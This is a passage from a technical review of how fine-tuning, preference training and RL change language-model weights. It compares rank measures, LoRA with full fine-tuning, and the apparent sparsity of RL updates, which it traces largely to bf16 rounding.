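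Hu and colleagues also compared a delta with the matrix it changes. For a rank-4 delta in the middle of GPT-3, they measured how strongly the old matrix already connected the delta's four input directions to its four output directions. The norm of that connection was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the old matrix's four strongest directions. The delta itself had a norm of 6.91. They concluded that fine-tuning amplifies features that the model had learned but not emphasised, here by a factor of about 20. This supports reweighting only weakly, because the original connection was so faint that one could almost as fairly call the amplified one new.

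LoRA can only produce low-rank deltas, so its success shows that such a delta can be enough for a task, but doesn't show what rank the delta from ordinary training has. Many different deltas can have the same effect on a task. The delta affects a matrix's output only through the product ΔWx, so if a task's inputs x lie mostly along a few directions, the delta can change how the matrix acts on the remaining directions almost arbitrarily without changing the answers. A full-rank delta may then behave like a low-rank one, and nothing forces ordinary training to find the low-rank one. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language that the model had not seen in pretraining.

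### Full fine-tuning compared with LoRA

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tried harder tasks with Llama 2 7B. They trained it on about 110,000 programming questions with answers, then tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Full fine-tuning reached 49.7%. LoRA reached 35.8% with rank 16, 41.7% with rank 64 and 49.8% with rank 256. When they continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, even rank 256 scored lower than full fine-tuning, 22.4% against 26.3%. But when they trained on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad collection of instructions and conversations, low-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, school mathematics and general knowledge. The rank a task needs evidently depends on how far the task is from what the model can already do.

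They then applied the SVD to the deltas from full training on code. Capturing 90% of the energy in these deltas required ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical LoRA adapters. This was already true at the first checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, and the required rank grew with further training. MLP matrices required higher ranks than attention matrices.

Biderman and colleagues caution that they analysed only continued pretraining, which may change the weights differently from instruction training. They also caution that reconstructing a delta may take more directions than performing the task does.

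In a query matrix 4,096 numbers wide, the delta's singular values fell off at much the same rate as those of the base matrix, which needs about 2,000 directions to hold 90% of its energy. A random square matrix of that width needs about 2,100. Biderman and colleagues noticed that adding faint random noise to a weight matrix gives similar spectra. So the high rank could mean that training used thousands of meaningful directions, or only that this measure barely distinguishes a trained delta from noise.

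*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weights differently even when they reach the same accuracy. The paper compared the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the base matrix. It called a fine-tuned vector an *intruder dimension* if its cosine with every base vector was below a threshold. Models trained with LoRA had many intruder dimensions, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none.

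This makes sense geometrically, because a delta with all its energy in a few directions can make one of them stronger than most of the directions already in the matrix. Spreading the same energy over hundreds of directions leaves no single one standing out. Consistent with this, the intruder dimensions disappeared when Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on mathematics with LoRA of rank 2,048.

An intruder dimension looks much like an added part, since it is a strong direction with no counterpart in the base model. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested what intruders do by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics with rank 256, reducing it to 30% of its strength lowered accuracy on the mathematics test by only 0.1%, but reduced the damage to the model's pretraining abilities by a third. In RoBERTa, shrinking a neighbouring direction from pretraining made that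 damage worse. Much of an intruder's effect is therefore to interfere with the base model rather than to support the new skill. But at rank 16, the same reduction lowered mathematics accuracy by 15%, so with few directions available, the intruders also carried part of the skill.

The training method also affects the delta's rank when nothing limits it. Full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, which has 768-dimensional hidden vectors, gave deltas with an effective rank above 400. LoRA with r = 768 could also have produced a full-rank delta. The delta's effective rank appeared to stay above 100 with one common scaling of the adapter, but stayed below 50 with another. The low rank of a LoRA delta therefore reflects LoRA as well as the task.

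### Five ways to measure rank

Nearly every delta from full training is strictly full-rank, because its singular values are very unlikely to be exactly zero. Researchers therefore use softer measures of rank, and Altaf compares five of them. In the definitions here, σᵢ are the singular values in descending order, pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σⱼσⱼ² is each direction's share of the energy, and qᵢ = σᵢ/Σⱼσⱼ is its share of the sum of the singular values.

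The last column gives their values for a matrix with 100 singular values, one of which is 10 while the other 99 are 1.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 100 |
| 90% energy rank | fewest directions that together hold 90% of the energy | 81 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ) | about 88 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σ pᵢ² | about 3.9 |
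| Stable rank | Σ σᵢ²/σ₁² = 1/p₁ | about 2 |

The total energy is 100 + 99 = 199. The strongest direction holds 100 of it, just over half, so the stable rank is 199/100 = 1.99. Reaching 90% of the energy (179.1) takes the strongest direction and 80 of the others. All 100 singular values are above the threshold of 0.1.

One could therefore correctly describe the same matrix as full-rank or as having a rank of about 2. It uses 100 directions, and one of them is as strong as all the others combined. The first three measures depend mostly on how many directions there are, and the last two depend mostly on how unevenly the energy is spread. If a paper reports only one of these measures, its choice can make a delta look diffuse or compact.

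### The delta next to noise

Altaf's remedy is to report each measure together with its value for a random matrix of the same shape. A random m × n matrix has a stable rank of about mn/(√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the maximum if the matrix is square. A random 896 × 896 matrix therefore has a stable rank of about 224, so a weight delta of that shape with the same stable rank doesn't show evidence of structure by this measure.

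Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights of two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: Alpaca instructions with answers (ordinary SFT), Wikipedia articles, the same articles with the words in each randomly shuffled, and Python code. All runs used the same optimiser settings and nearly the same number of tokens. Two further runs started from the Qwen SFT model and used DPO, one with real preference labels and one with half the labels swapped.

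The table gives the Qwen results. All but the last column are percentages of the maximum possible rank, averaged over the attention and MLP matrices.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank | Energy in top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT delta | 97.3 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 38.1 | 9.7 | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia delta | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 36.5 | 9.3 | 4.0% |
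| Code delta | 97.5 | 81.7 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 9.4 | 3.8% |
| Shuffled-words delta | 94.1 | 74.5 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 4.2 | 9.0% |
| DPO delta | 96.6 | 81.0 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 5.3 | 5.8% |
| DPO delta, half the labels swapped | 96.7 | 81.1 | 53.7 | 30.4 | 5.5 | 5.7% |
| Noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 43.6 | 0.6% |
| Base model's weights | 97.6 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 53.7 | 17.8 | 2.2% |

By the threshold count, the SFT delta is at 97% of full rank, almost the same as noise. But its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and in SmolLM2-360M it is 14 times lower.

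The SFT delta has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Its top direction holds nearly seven times as much energy as that of a random matrix, but this is only 4.2% of the delta's total, and most of the energy is in the tail. Even with the top direction removed from both, the delta has a much lower stable rank than the random matrix, at 12.6% of the maximum compared with 44.0%.

The SFT delta is less random than noise, but the base model's own weights are too, so that comparison alone shows little. Measured by stable rank, the delta is about twice as concentrated as those weights, and more than five times as concentrated in SmolLM2, so training does strongly favour some directions. The other runs address whether those directions have anything to do with following instructions.

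### Does instruction training leave a special shape?

In Qwen, the stable ranks after training on instructions, Wikipedia and code are almost the same, and the differences are too small to distinguish from variation between layers. In SmolLM2, the stable rank does depend on the data, but instruction data falls between the other two. The stable rank is 2.0% of the maximum for Wikipedia, 2.5% for instructions and 3.4% for code. Repeating a run with another random seed and another sample of data changes it by at most 0.03 percentage points.

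One flaw in this comparison is that the code runs took fewer than half as many training steps as SFT, because the Python files are long. When Altaf trained on enough code to match SFT's step count, the code deltas became less concentrated and moved further from the SFT ones, so the amount of training matters as well as the kind of text.

The data has more influence on which directions a delta uses. Altaf took the 16 strongest output directions of each delta and measured their overlap between runs. An overlap of 1 means the two sets span the same space, and two random sets would overlap by 0.02 to 0.04. In SmolLM2, runs on the same kind of data overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51, but runs on different kinds (instructions, Wikipedia and code) overlapped by only 0.12 to 0.13. The difference was smaller in Qwen, where the overlap was 0.26 to 0.32 for the same kind of data and 0.20 to 0.22 for different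 kinds.

The DPO control is the most informative. It used the same 10,000 prompts and pairs of answers as the run with real labels, but Altaf swapped "better" and "worse" in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On pairs held back from training, the model with real labels preferred the better answer 65% of the time, while the control was at chance (51%). Yet their deltas had the same size and nearly the same stable rank. The directions of the two deltas overlapped by 0.27, about as much as those of two runs with real labels and different seeds (0.28).

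The preferences therefore account for almost nothing measurable in the shape of that DPO delta or in its strongest directions, probably because each pair pushes the weights to raise one answer's probability and lower the other's even if the pair is labeled wrongly. Most of those pushes have little to do with a general preference. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to find alignment in a delta's strongest directions.

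Altaf tested only one model, with half a billion parameters, and even with real labels it learned the preferences only modestly (a second seed reached 74%). Half of the control's labels were also left unswapped, so they match the real run's. Longer training, or a larger model that learned the preferences well, might leave a clearer trace.

Training on shuffled words gave the most concentrated delta in both models, with 9% of the energy in a single direction in Qwen and 21% in SmolLM2. This happened even though text in random order teaches little beyond how often each word occurs, and the models never learned to predict it well. Altaf suspected that the delta mainly pushes the output towards common words. But the top directions of the SFT and code deltas also lined up with word frequency in later layers, so this doesn't explain why the shuffled-word delta is more concentrated, and the cause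 is still unknown. Since nearly meaningless text produced the lowest stable rank, a low value doesn't prove that the delta contains a compact and useful mechanism.

### Thirteen released pairs

Released models get much longer and more varied post-training than these runs. Altaf measured thirteen pairs, and the results are again given as percentages of the maximum rank. The Coder and Math models had further pretraining instead of instruction training. The last column gives the share of weights whose stored value did not change.

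| Delta | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M instruct | 97.1 | 8.6 | 35.4 | 2.5% |
| SmolLM2-360M instruct | 96.4 | 3.9 | 35.6 | 2.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B instruct | 95.9 | 7.5 | 33.6 | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct | 99.0 | 28.0 | 43.4 | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 96.9 | 5.1 | 43.2 | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 98.9 | 12.4 | 34.2 | 1.5% |
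| Qwen3-8B | 98.0 | 8.2 | 37.3 | 2.1% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT | 93.9 | 8.0 | 33.6 | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 90.8 | 1.2 | 33.6 | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL | 92.2 | 1.3 | 33.6 | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 98.1 | 19.4 | 43.4 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 98.7 | 19.1 | 43.2 | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 20.0 | 43.2 | 0.1% |

The pattern from the small runs holds in every pair. The deltas are above 90% of full rank when measured by counting, but their stable ranks are 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of noise. Each matrix has, on average, between 22 and 243 directions stronger than any direction in a random matrix of the same size and shape. These strong directions number more than a handful, but far fewer than the full rank.

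Instruction training doesn't stand out here either. The Coder delta is more concentrated than the instruct delta among the 0.5B Qwen models, but less concentrated among the 1.5B ones. These models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. The stable rank of Qwen2.5-0.5B's instruct delta is oddly high, almost three times that of Altaf's own SFT delta from the same base model, and the reason is unclear.

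Rounding error affects the measured rank of three of the deltas. Developers usually release weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps about 8 significant binary digits. If training changes a weight by less than the format can register, the stored value stays the same, and when the stored value does change, the difference is slightly off. These errors behave like a small random matrix, which has full rank.

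In OLMo 2, only 13% of the directions in the DPO delta and 3% in the RL delta are stronger than rounding alone could produce. The threshold counts of over 90% for these deltas may therefore consist largely of rounding errors. The same problem could affect any claim that an RL delta has nearly full rank if the claim relies on counting singular values above a threshold. Rounding matters less in the third case, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where 78% of the directions exceed the rounding level. Rounding adds many tiny singular values, which hardly affect the stable rank, but Altaf still draws no conclusion about preference training from OLMo's very low stable ranks.

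A delta can even have a higher stable rank than the matrix it changes without raising that matrix's stable rank much. Qi and colleagues measured stable ranks of 109 to 184 in most pretrained weights, and 382 in the SFT delta of one model, MiMo. Adding that delta raised the stable rank of the weights by only about 5, or 1.3% of the delta's own stable rank. A small delta can hardly move the large singular values that determine the stable rank, so this result doesn't show that the base model already had what SFT added.

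### Why RL concentrates the delta

Several studies find that deltas from preference training and RL are more concentrated than those from SFT, or become so as training goes on. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) tracked deltas through preference training and found that they became concentrated in a small group of strong directions, though a considerable tail of weaker ones remained. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied models that take both images and text. From the middle layers onwards, the singular values fell off more steeply in the RL deltas than in the SFT deltas.

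A weight delta's effect can be concentrated in one direction without the delta being low-rank. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that the first direction of an RL delta accounts for most of the gain in reasoning but does not hold most of the energy.

In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by training rank-16 LoRA adapters for eight Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems, at learning rates (step sizes) from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻³. They computed effective rank from the energy shares pᵢ instead of qᵢ, which makes it more sensitive to strong directions. For the matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1, it would be about 20 instead of 88.

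With RL, the effective rank fell during training at every learning rate. With SFT, it fell at the lowest and highest rates but rose at moderate ones after about 25 steps. The moderate rates gave the best accuracy in the models that benefited from SFT.

The RL method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to the same problem and training weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average. If one of four answers is right, its weight is 0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. Liu and colleagues moved from SFT to GRPO in steps to see which ingredient mattered:

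| Method | Answers used for training | Weight of each answer | Effective rank at moderate learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | reference solutions | 1 | rises |
| Rejection sampling | the model's own, sampled in advance | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | rises |
| Rejection sampling with baseline | the same as above | reward minus group average | falls |
| GRPO | the model's own, sampled during training | reward minus group average | falls |

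Training on the model's own answers had little effect on the trend, but subtracting the group's average reversed it. The subtraction makes the weights on the answers in each group add up to zero, so whatever all the answers to a problem have in common largely cancels out, and the model learns from the differences between them.

Liu and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model that has two opposing effects. Fitting the task concentrates the delta in the directions that respond most strongly, in proportion to the learning rate. Random variation between training samples spreads the energy more evenly, in proportion to the square of the learning rate. SFT therefore needs a fairly high learning rate before its effective rank rises. Subtracting the average weakens the spreading more than the concentrating, so the delta narrows even at learning rates where it would otherwise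 widen.

The experiment used adapters of rank 16, so the effective rank could not exceed 16, and the effect in full training may differ. But it does show that changing how training weights the answers can make a delta more concentrated. An RL delta can therefore be more concentrated than an SFT delta even if RL has not built a more compact mechanism.

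## Why do reinforcement-learning updates look sparse?

A delta can also be compact because most individual weights stay exactly the same, which singular values don't show. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern for RL in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. In the ten models of their main comparison, 68.5% to 96% of the weights had the same stored value before and after RL. After SFT, the share was only 6% to 15%. They concluded that RL trains a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model effectively unchanged, which sounds a lot like an added mechanism.

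Their measure, update sparsity, is the share of weights that did not change. They treated two stored values as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. An appendix repeats the count with stricter tolerances, and for some models the choice matters a great deal:

| Model after training | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
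| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO (preference training) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-ORPO-beta | ORPO (preference training) | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO (RL) | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO (RL) | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME (RL) | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO (RL) | 86.0% | – |

Mukherjee and colleagues use "RL" broadly. Six of their ten models had preference training such as DPO, and only four were trained on answers they had just sampled. So whatever causes the sparsity isn't specific to RL. The appendix lists a preference-trained model whose sparsity, 53.2%, is below the paper's headline range.

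All layers and nearly all matrices had a similar share of changed weights, except for the scales in the normalisation steps, which hardly changed. The deltas had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank, which Mukherjee and colleagues took to mean that the few changed weights span almost everything a matrix can represent. But changes scattered at random over a matrix would also give nearly full rank, and so would rounding errors of the kind Altaf found in OLMo 2.

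### Retraining only the changed weights

If the changed weights form a working unit, training only those weights should give the same result as ordinary training. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model twice from the same starting point, with the same data and settings. They trained it normally in the first run, then in the second set the gradient to zero for every weight that had ended the first run unchanged. They made this comparison once with DPO and once with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps.

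The restricted runs did slightly better than the unrestricted ones. With DPO, the average over five tests was 41.9% rather than 40.3%, and with PRIME, accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.2% rather than 69.8%. The restricted and unrestricted runs also ended with nearly the same weights. 94.0% of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and all of them matched within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The restriction froze exactly the weights that ordinary training had left unchanged, so it should make little difference. The tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is also very loose. At the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ used in both experiments, a weight typically needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far, so even the model from before training might pass much of the same check. Training an equally large random set of weights would have been a useful control.

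Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. They argue that a model's weights need little adjustment when it trains on text close to what it would have written itself. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own outputs left about 7% unchanged. An explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model had little effect, since 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with it and 68.8% without it.

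Separate training runs also changed the same weights more often than expected by chance. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed each changed 36.7% of the weights. Of the weights that changed in one run, about 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance. When the seed, data and method all differed, 59.1% of the weights that changed under DPO also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

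An overlap of this size does not require a shared subnetwork. It can arise simply because some weights change more easily than others, which the number format guarantees. Suppose that half the weights have a 60% chance of changing in any run and the other half have a 10% chance. Each run would then change 35% of the weights, and 53% of those would also change in a second, independent run.

### What bf16 hides

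A bf16 number consists of a sign, a power of two and seven more binary digits. Those seven digits give 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, and the gap between values doubles at each power. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. If the weight starts on one of these values and training moves it by less than half the gap (about 0.00006), it rounds back to where it started.

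RL steps are much smaller than that. Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size. The gradient's size largely cancels out, so each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less. At a typical RL learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it takes about 60 steps in the same direction to change the stored value of a weight of 0.02.

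SFT often uses much larger steps. For example, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an SFT run on Qwen3-14B with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and an RL run with a rate of 10⁻⁶. The table shows how many full-sized steps in the same direction a weight needs at each rate.

| Size of the weight | Gap between stored values | Steps at 10⁻⁶ (RL) | Steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵ (SFT) |
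|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.000031 | 16 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 62 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 245 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.0078 | 3,907 | 79 |

A 50-fold difference in learning rate could by itself explain much of the difference in sparsity between SFT and RL. Normalisation scales are often close to 1, so the last row may also explain why they hardly change.

In large RL systems, one group of machines trains the model while another generates answers, and sending the full weights from the first to the second after every step is slow. To reduce this traffic, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) studied sparse updates in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. They trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters using GRPO and found that about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. Sending only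 the changed values cut the traffic more than a hundredfold and reproduced the bf16 weights exactly.

The gradients were not sparse at all: about 99% of them were non-zero at every step. Miahi and Belilovsky show that Adam can't move a weight in one step by more than

η √((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂)),

where η is the learning rate and β₁ and β₂ set how quickly Adam's two running averages forget old gradients. With common default settings this is 10η, but a typical step is closer to η. A step has to be roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to register in bf16, so at their learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, typical steps register only for weights smaller than about 0.0008. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in the five models are larger than that.

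The small steps are not lost, because training software usually keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and rounds it to bf16 for each pass through the network. Updates accumulate in the master copy until the rounded value changes. So 99% of the weights can stay the same in a single step, while a much smaller share stays the same over a whole run. Mukherjee and colleagues compared 21 checkpoints of a PRIME run and described 72% of the weights as never updated. Most of those weights probably did receive updates in the master copy, but too small to show in the saved checkpoints.

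If rounding causes the sparsity, larger steps or a finer number format should remove it. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate and found that the sparsity largely disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky also saw the sparsity fall as the learning rate rose, although training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Both papers cite an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) in which the sparsity almost disappeared when the weights were in 32-bit format.

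These results leave less of the apparent sparsity for the training data to explain. Data close to the model's own outputs may well produce smaller gradients, but Adam's updates change little when all gradients shrink by the same factor. The data could still matter if it makes a weight's updates change direction more often, so that they cancel over time. Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison can't settle this because it combines released models with new runs, and they acknowledge that fully controlled experiments were too expensive. A proper test would vary only the data, with the same learning rate and number of steps.

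### How many weights change?

Zhu and colleagues point out that a fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ is a poor way to count changes in bf16, because the gap between stored values depends on the size of the weight. A weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ moves past more than a hundred stored values, but it counts as unchanged under this tolerance. They instead used a relative tolerance of one part in a thousand, which is so strict that two bf16 values count as equal only if they are identical.

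| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT (DeepSeek's 1.5B reasoning model) | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek's 1.5B reasoning model | RL on mathematics (DeepScaleR) | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek's 1.5B reasoning model | long RL on mixed tasks (ProRL v2) | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT (Klear-Reasoner-SFT) | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-SFT | RL (Klear-Reasoner) | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT (UniReason) | 18.8% |
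| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL (UniReason) | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL (UloRL) | 91.7% |

In the RL runs examined, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged. The gap between SFT and RL remains, but RL no longer looks confined to a small part of the model. RL changed over 60% of the weights in the ProRL runs, which lasted more than 3,000 steps.

The long runs also cast doubt on Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that sparsity soon stops falling. Sparsity settled at around 80% in their PRIME run, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged after 8,000 steps. But R1-Zero is a far larger model, and they found that larger models in the same family tend to have more unchanged weights. Because steps accumulate in a master copy, the share of changed weights should keep growing as long as the weights keep drifting.

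Bai and colleagues, however, found that about 98% of the weights differed from the base model in every SFT and RL version of Qwen3-14B they compared. They concluded that SFT and RL models behave differently because of their training objectives, not because of how much of the model each method changes.

These seem to be the same released models in which Zhu and colleagues found 18.8% of the weights unchanged after SFT and 68.3% after RL. A stricter tolerance or a finer number format could make more weights count as changed, but it would not explain why the versions look so alike. Bai and colleagues report 97.83% and 97.80% for the two SFT versions and 97.81% for the RL version, and 55.23% for the normalisation scales in all three. The total size of the change also differs by less than 2%, even though the learning rates differed 50-fold.

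The most likely explanation is that Bai and colleagues subtracted the post-trained version of Qwen3-14B instead of the base version. Qi and colleagues may have done the same. Each delta would then contain the same difference between the two Qwen releases, which would be much larger than the effects of the new training. Bai and colleagues' numbers also seem inconsistent, because the 1.44 billion changed weights they count are about a tenth of the weights in a 14-billion-parameter model, not 98%. Until someone repeats the measurement with a confirmed parent model, the figures from Zhu and colleagues are more credible.

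### Why different runs change the same weights

Zhu and colleagues agree that bf16 makes the updates look sparse, but they don't think rounding fully explains it. They compared five RL runs that started from DeepSeek's 1.5B reasoning model and used different data and methods. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In one middle block, this overlap was 0.55 to 0.60 for the seven kinds of matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

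The changed weights also formed stripes. Some rows of the query, key and value matrices changed much more than others, as did some columns of the attention-output matrix. The same rows and columns stood out after 240, 720 and 1,200 steps of a run, while the total number of changed weights kept growing. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the pretrained model determines where RL changes the weights, and they explain it with three "gates".

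One gate is the small size of each policy step. (The policy is the model viewed as a source of answers.) Because RL only reweights the model's own answers, one update changes its output probabilities only slightly. Zhu and colleagues measure this change with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If one step changes the distribution by at most K, the weight change satisfies approximately

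‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K/μ),

where μ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs to the weights in any direction that the update uses. Many RL methods also limit how far a single update can change the probability of a token, which keeps K small even without an explicit penalty. This would explain why removing the penalty made so little difference in Mukherjee and colleagues' test. But the formula covers only one step, so it does not limit the total change over a long run.

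Another gate is the geometry of the pretrained weights. Zhu and colleagues argue that small steps end up in directions that affect the model's outputs less, away from the strongest singular directions of each matrix. Their mathematics uses standard bounds, such as Weyl's inequality, that hold even for a random change in the weights, so the claim that RL favours particular directions has to rest on experiments.

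Rounding is the last gate. It hides small changes, so the weights that RL pushes only weakly appear not to have changed at all.

To test the role of geometry, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from its strongest singular directions and called the largest entries of the result its principal weights. RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. When they excluded principal weights that were also small, the overlap between the remaining principal weights and the weights RL changed fell further.

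Rounding alone could produce this pattern, because the principal weights tend to be large and bf16 hides small changes to large weights. Separating the two explanations would require comparing principal and other weights of the same size, or measuring the changes in the 32-bit master copy.

They also ran RL with some of the weights frozen. Training only the principal half of the weights gave the slowest progress. Training the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, came closest to ordinary RL and reached similar accuracy. This result is useful in practice because these weights can be chosen before training begins. It has the same weakness as evidence about geometry, because the bf16 copy changes least when only large weights are trained.

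Two other results don't depend on counting stored values. RL rotated the strongest singular directions of the weights less than SFT did, and it changed the singular values less. But RL deltas are usually much smaller than SFT deltas, and smaller deltas would have this effect whatever their direction. PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts its adapters from the strongest directions of each matrix, gave no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA in RL and often made training collapse at high learning rates. This fits the theory better, although PiSSA's adapters also start out larger, so the same learning rate may change the weights more.

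The most direct test of the pretrained geometry changed individual weights while leaving the model's computation exactly the same. In one layer of Qwen3-4B-Base, Zhu and colleagues rotated the coordinates of the vectors that the attention value matrix produces and made the matching change in the output matrix. In another layer, they also shuffled the heads. After RL, the locations of the weights that RL changed in these two layers matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance, while the overlap in the other layers remained high.

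So the locations depend on the particular values of the pretrained weights, not on the data or on fixed positions in the architecture. But the rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so the overlap should collapse in the same way if small weights simply change more easily. After the heads are shuffled, RL might also change the same heads, and a position-by-position comparison would miss it, just as it would if someone reordered the neurons of an MLP.

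### What the rounded copy leaves out

Rounding can affect what a model learns as well as what researchers can measure. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, point out that in most RL software, the model learns from answers generated with the bf16 copy of its weights. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the weights in this copy changed at each step, and its behaviour lagged 50 to 150 steps behind that of the master copy.

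In one experiment, a model was trained for a single step on 64 logic puzzles and tested on the same puzzles. With 32-bit weights, accuracy rose from 17% to 84%. The bf16 copy was still at 19% after three steps. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from changes too small to appear in the bf16 weights.

This result favours diffuse reweighting. A single step at that learning rate moves each weight by only about a millionth, which seems too small to build a new mechanism for solving logic puzzles. More likely, the model could already solve many of them, and tiny changes to a very large number of weights were enough to bring out that ability. However, the experiment was small and did not test whether the gain carried over to new puzzles.

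Gao and Gao also cite *From Gradients to Capabilities* (2026), which compared the two copies directly in a related kind of training, where a model trains on its own answers with guidance from several teacher models. There, 97% of the 32-bit weights changed, but only 7% to 11% of their bf16 versions did.

The hidden changes can make the model worse. In a run on programming problems, the bf16 copy scored 59.8% on the HumanEval+ test, while the 32-bit master scored 9.1%. Five of nine runs with ordinary rounding had a gap of at least 12 points at some checkpoint. This is probably because rewards depend only on what the bf16 copy writes, so they don't constrain the part of the change that rounding removes. Anyone who releases such a model in a higher-precision format, or continues training from the master copy, may get a model that behaves quite differently from the bf16 copy that was rewarded.

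One remedy is to round at random. A value 30% of the way from one bf16 number to the next has a 30% chance of rounding up, so the bf16 copy equals the master copy on average. The method also computes the training loss on the same copy that generated the answers. With this method, 2% to 15% of the bf16 weights changed at each step, and the two copies' scores stayed within 3 points of each other. Accuracy was clearly higher than with ordinary rounding in 18 of 25 matched pairs of runs, and the average gain was 6.1 points.

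Zhu and colleagues report that Shenfeld and colleagues saw no such gain from 32-bit weights. This may be compatible with Gao and Gao's result, because their gains came mostly from tasks with long answers. The rounding method made little difference on short-answer tasks or where the model was already close to a perfect score. Gao and Gao tested models with at most 4 billion parameters and ran many settings only once, so the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

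### Is there a separate subnetwork?

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread evenly over the network, but Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, call the contributions of different layers and matrices "highly non-uniform". The two papers measured different things. Ghosh and colleagues trained LoRA adapters and measured how far the weights moved, while Mukherjee and colleagues mostly studied full training and counted how many weights changed.

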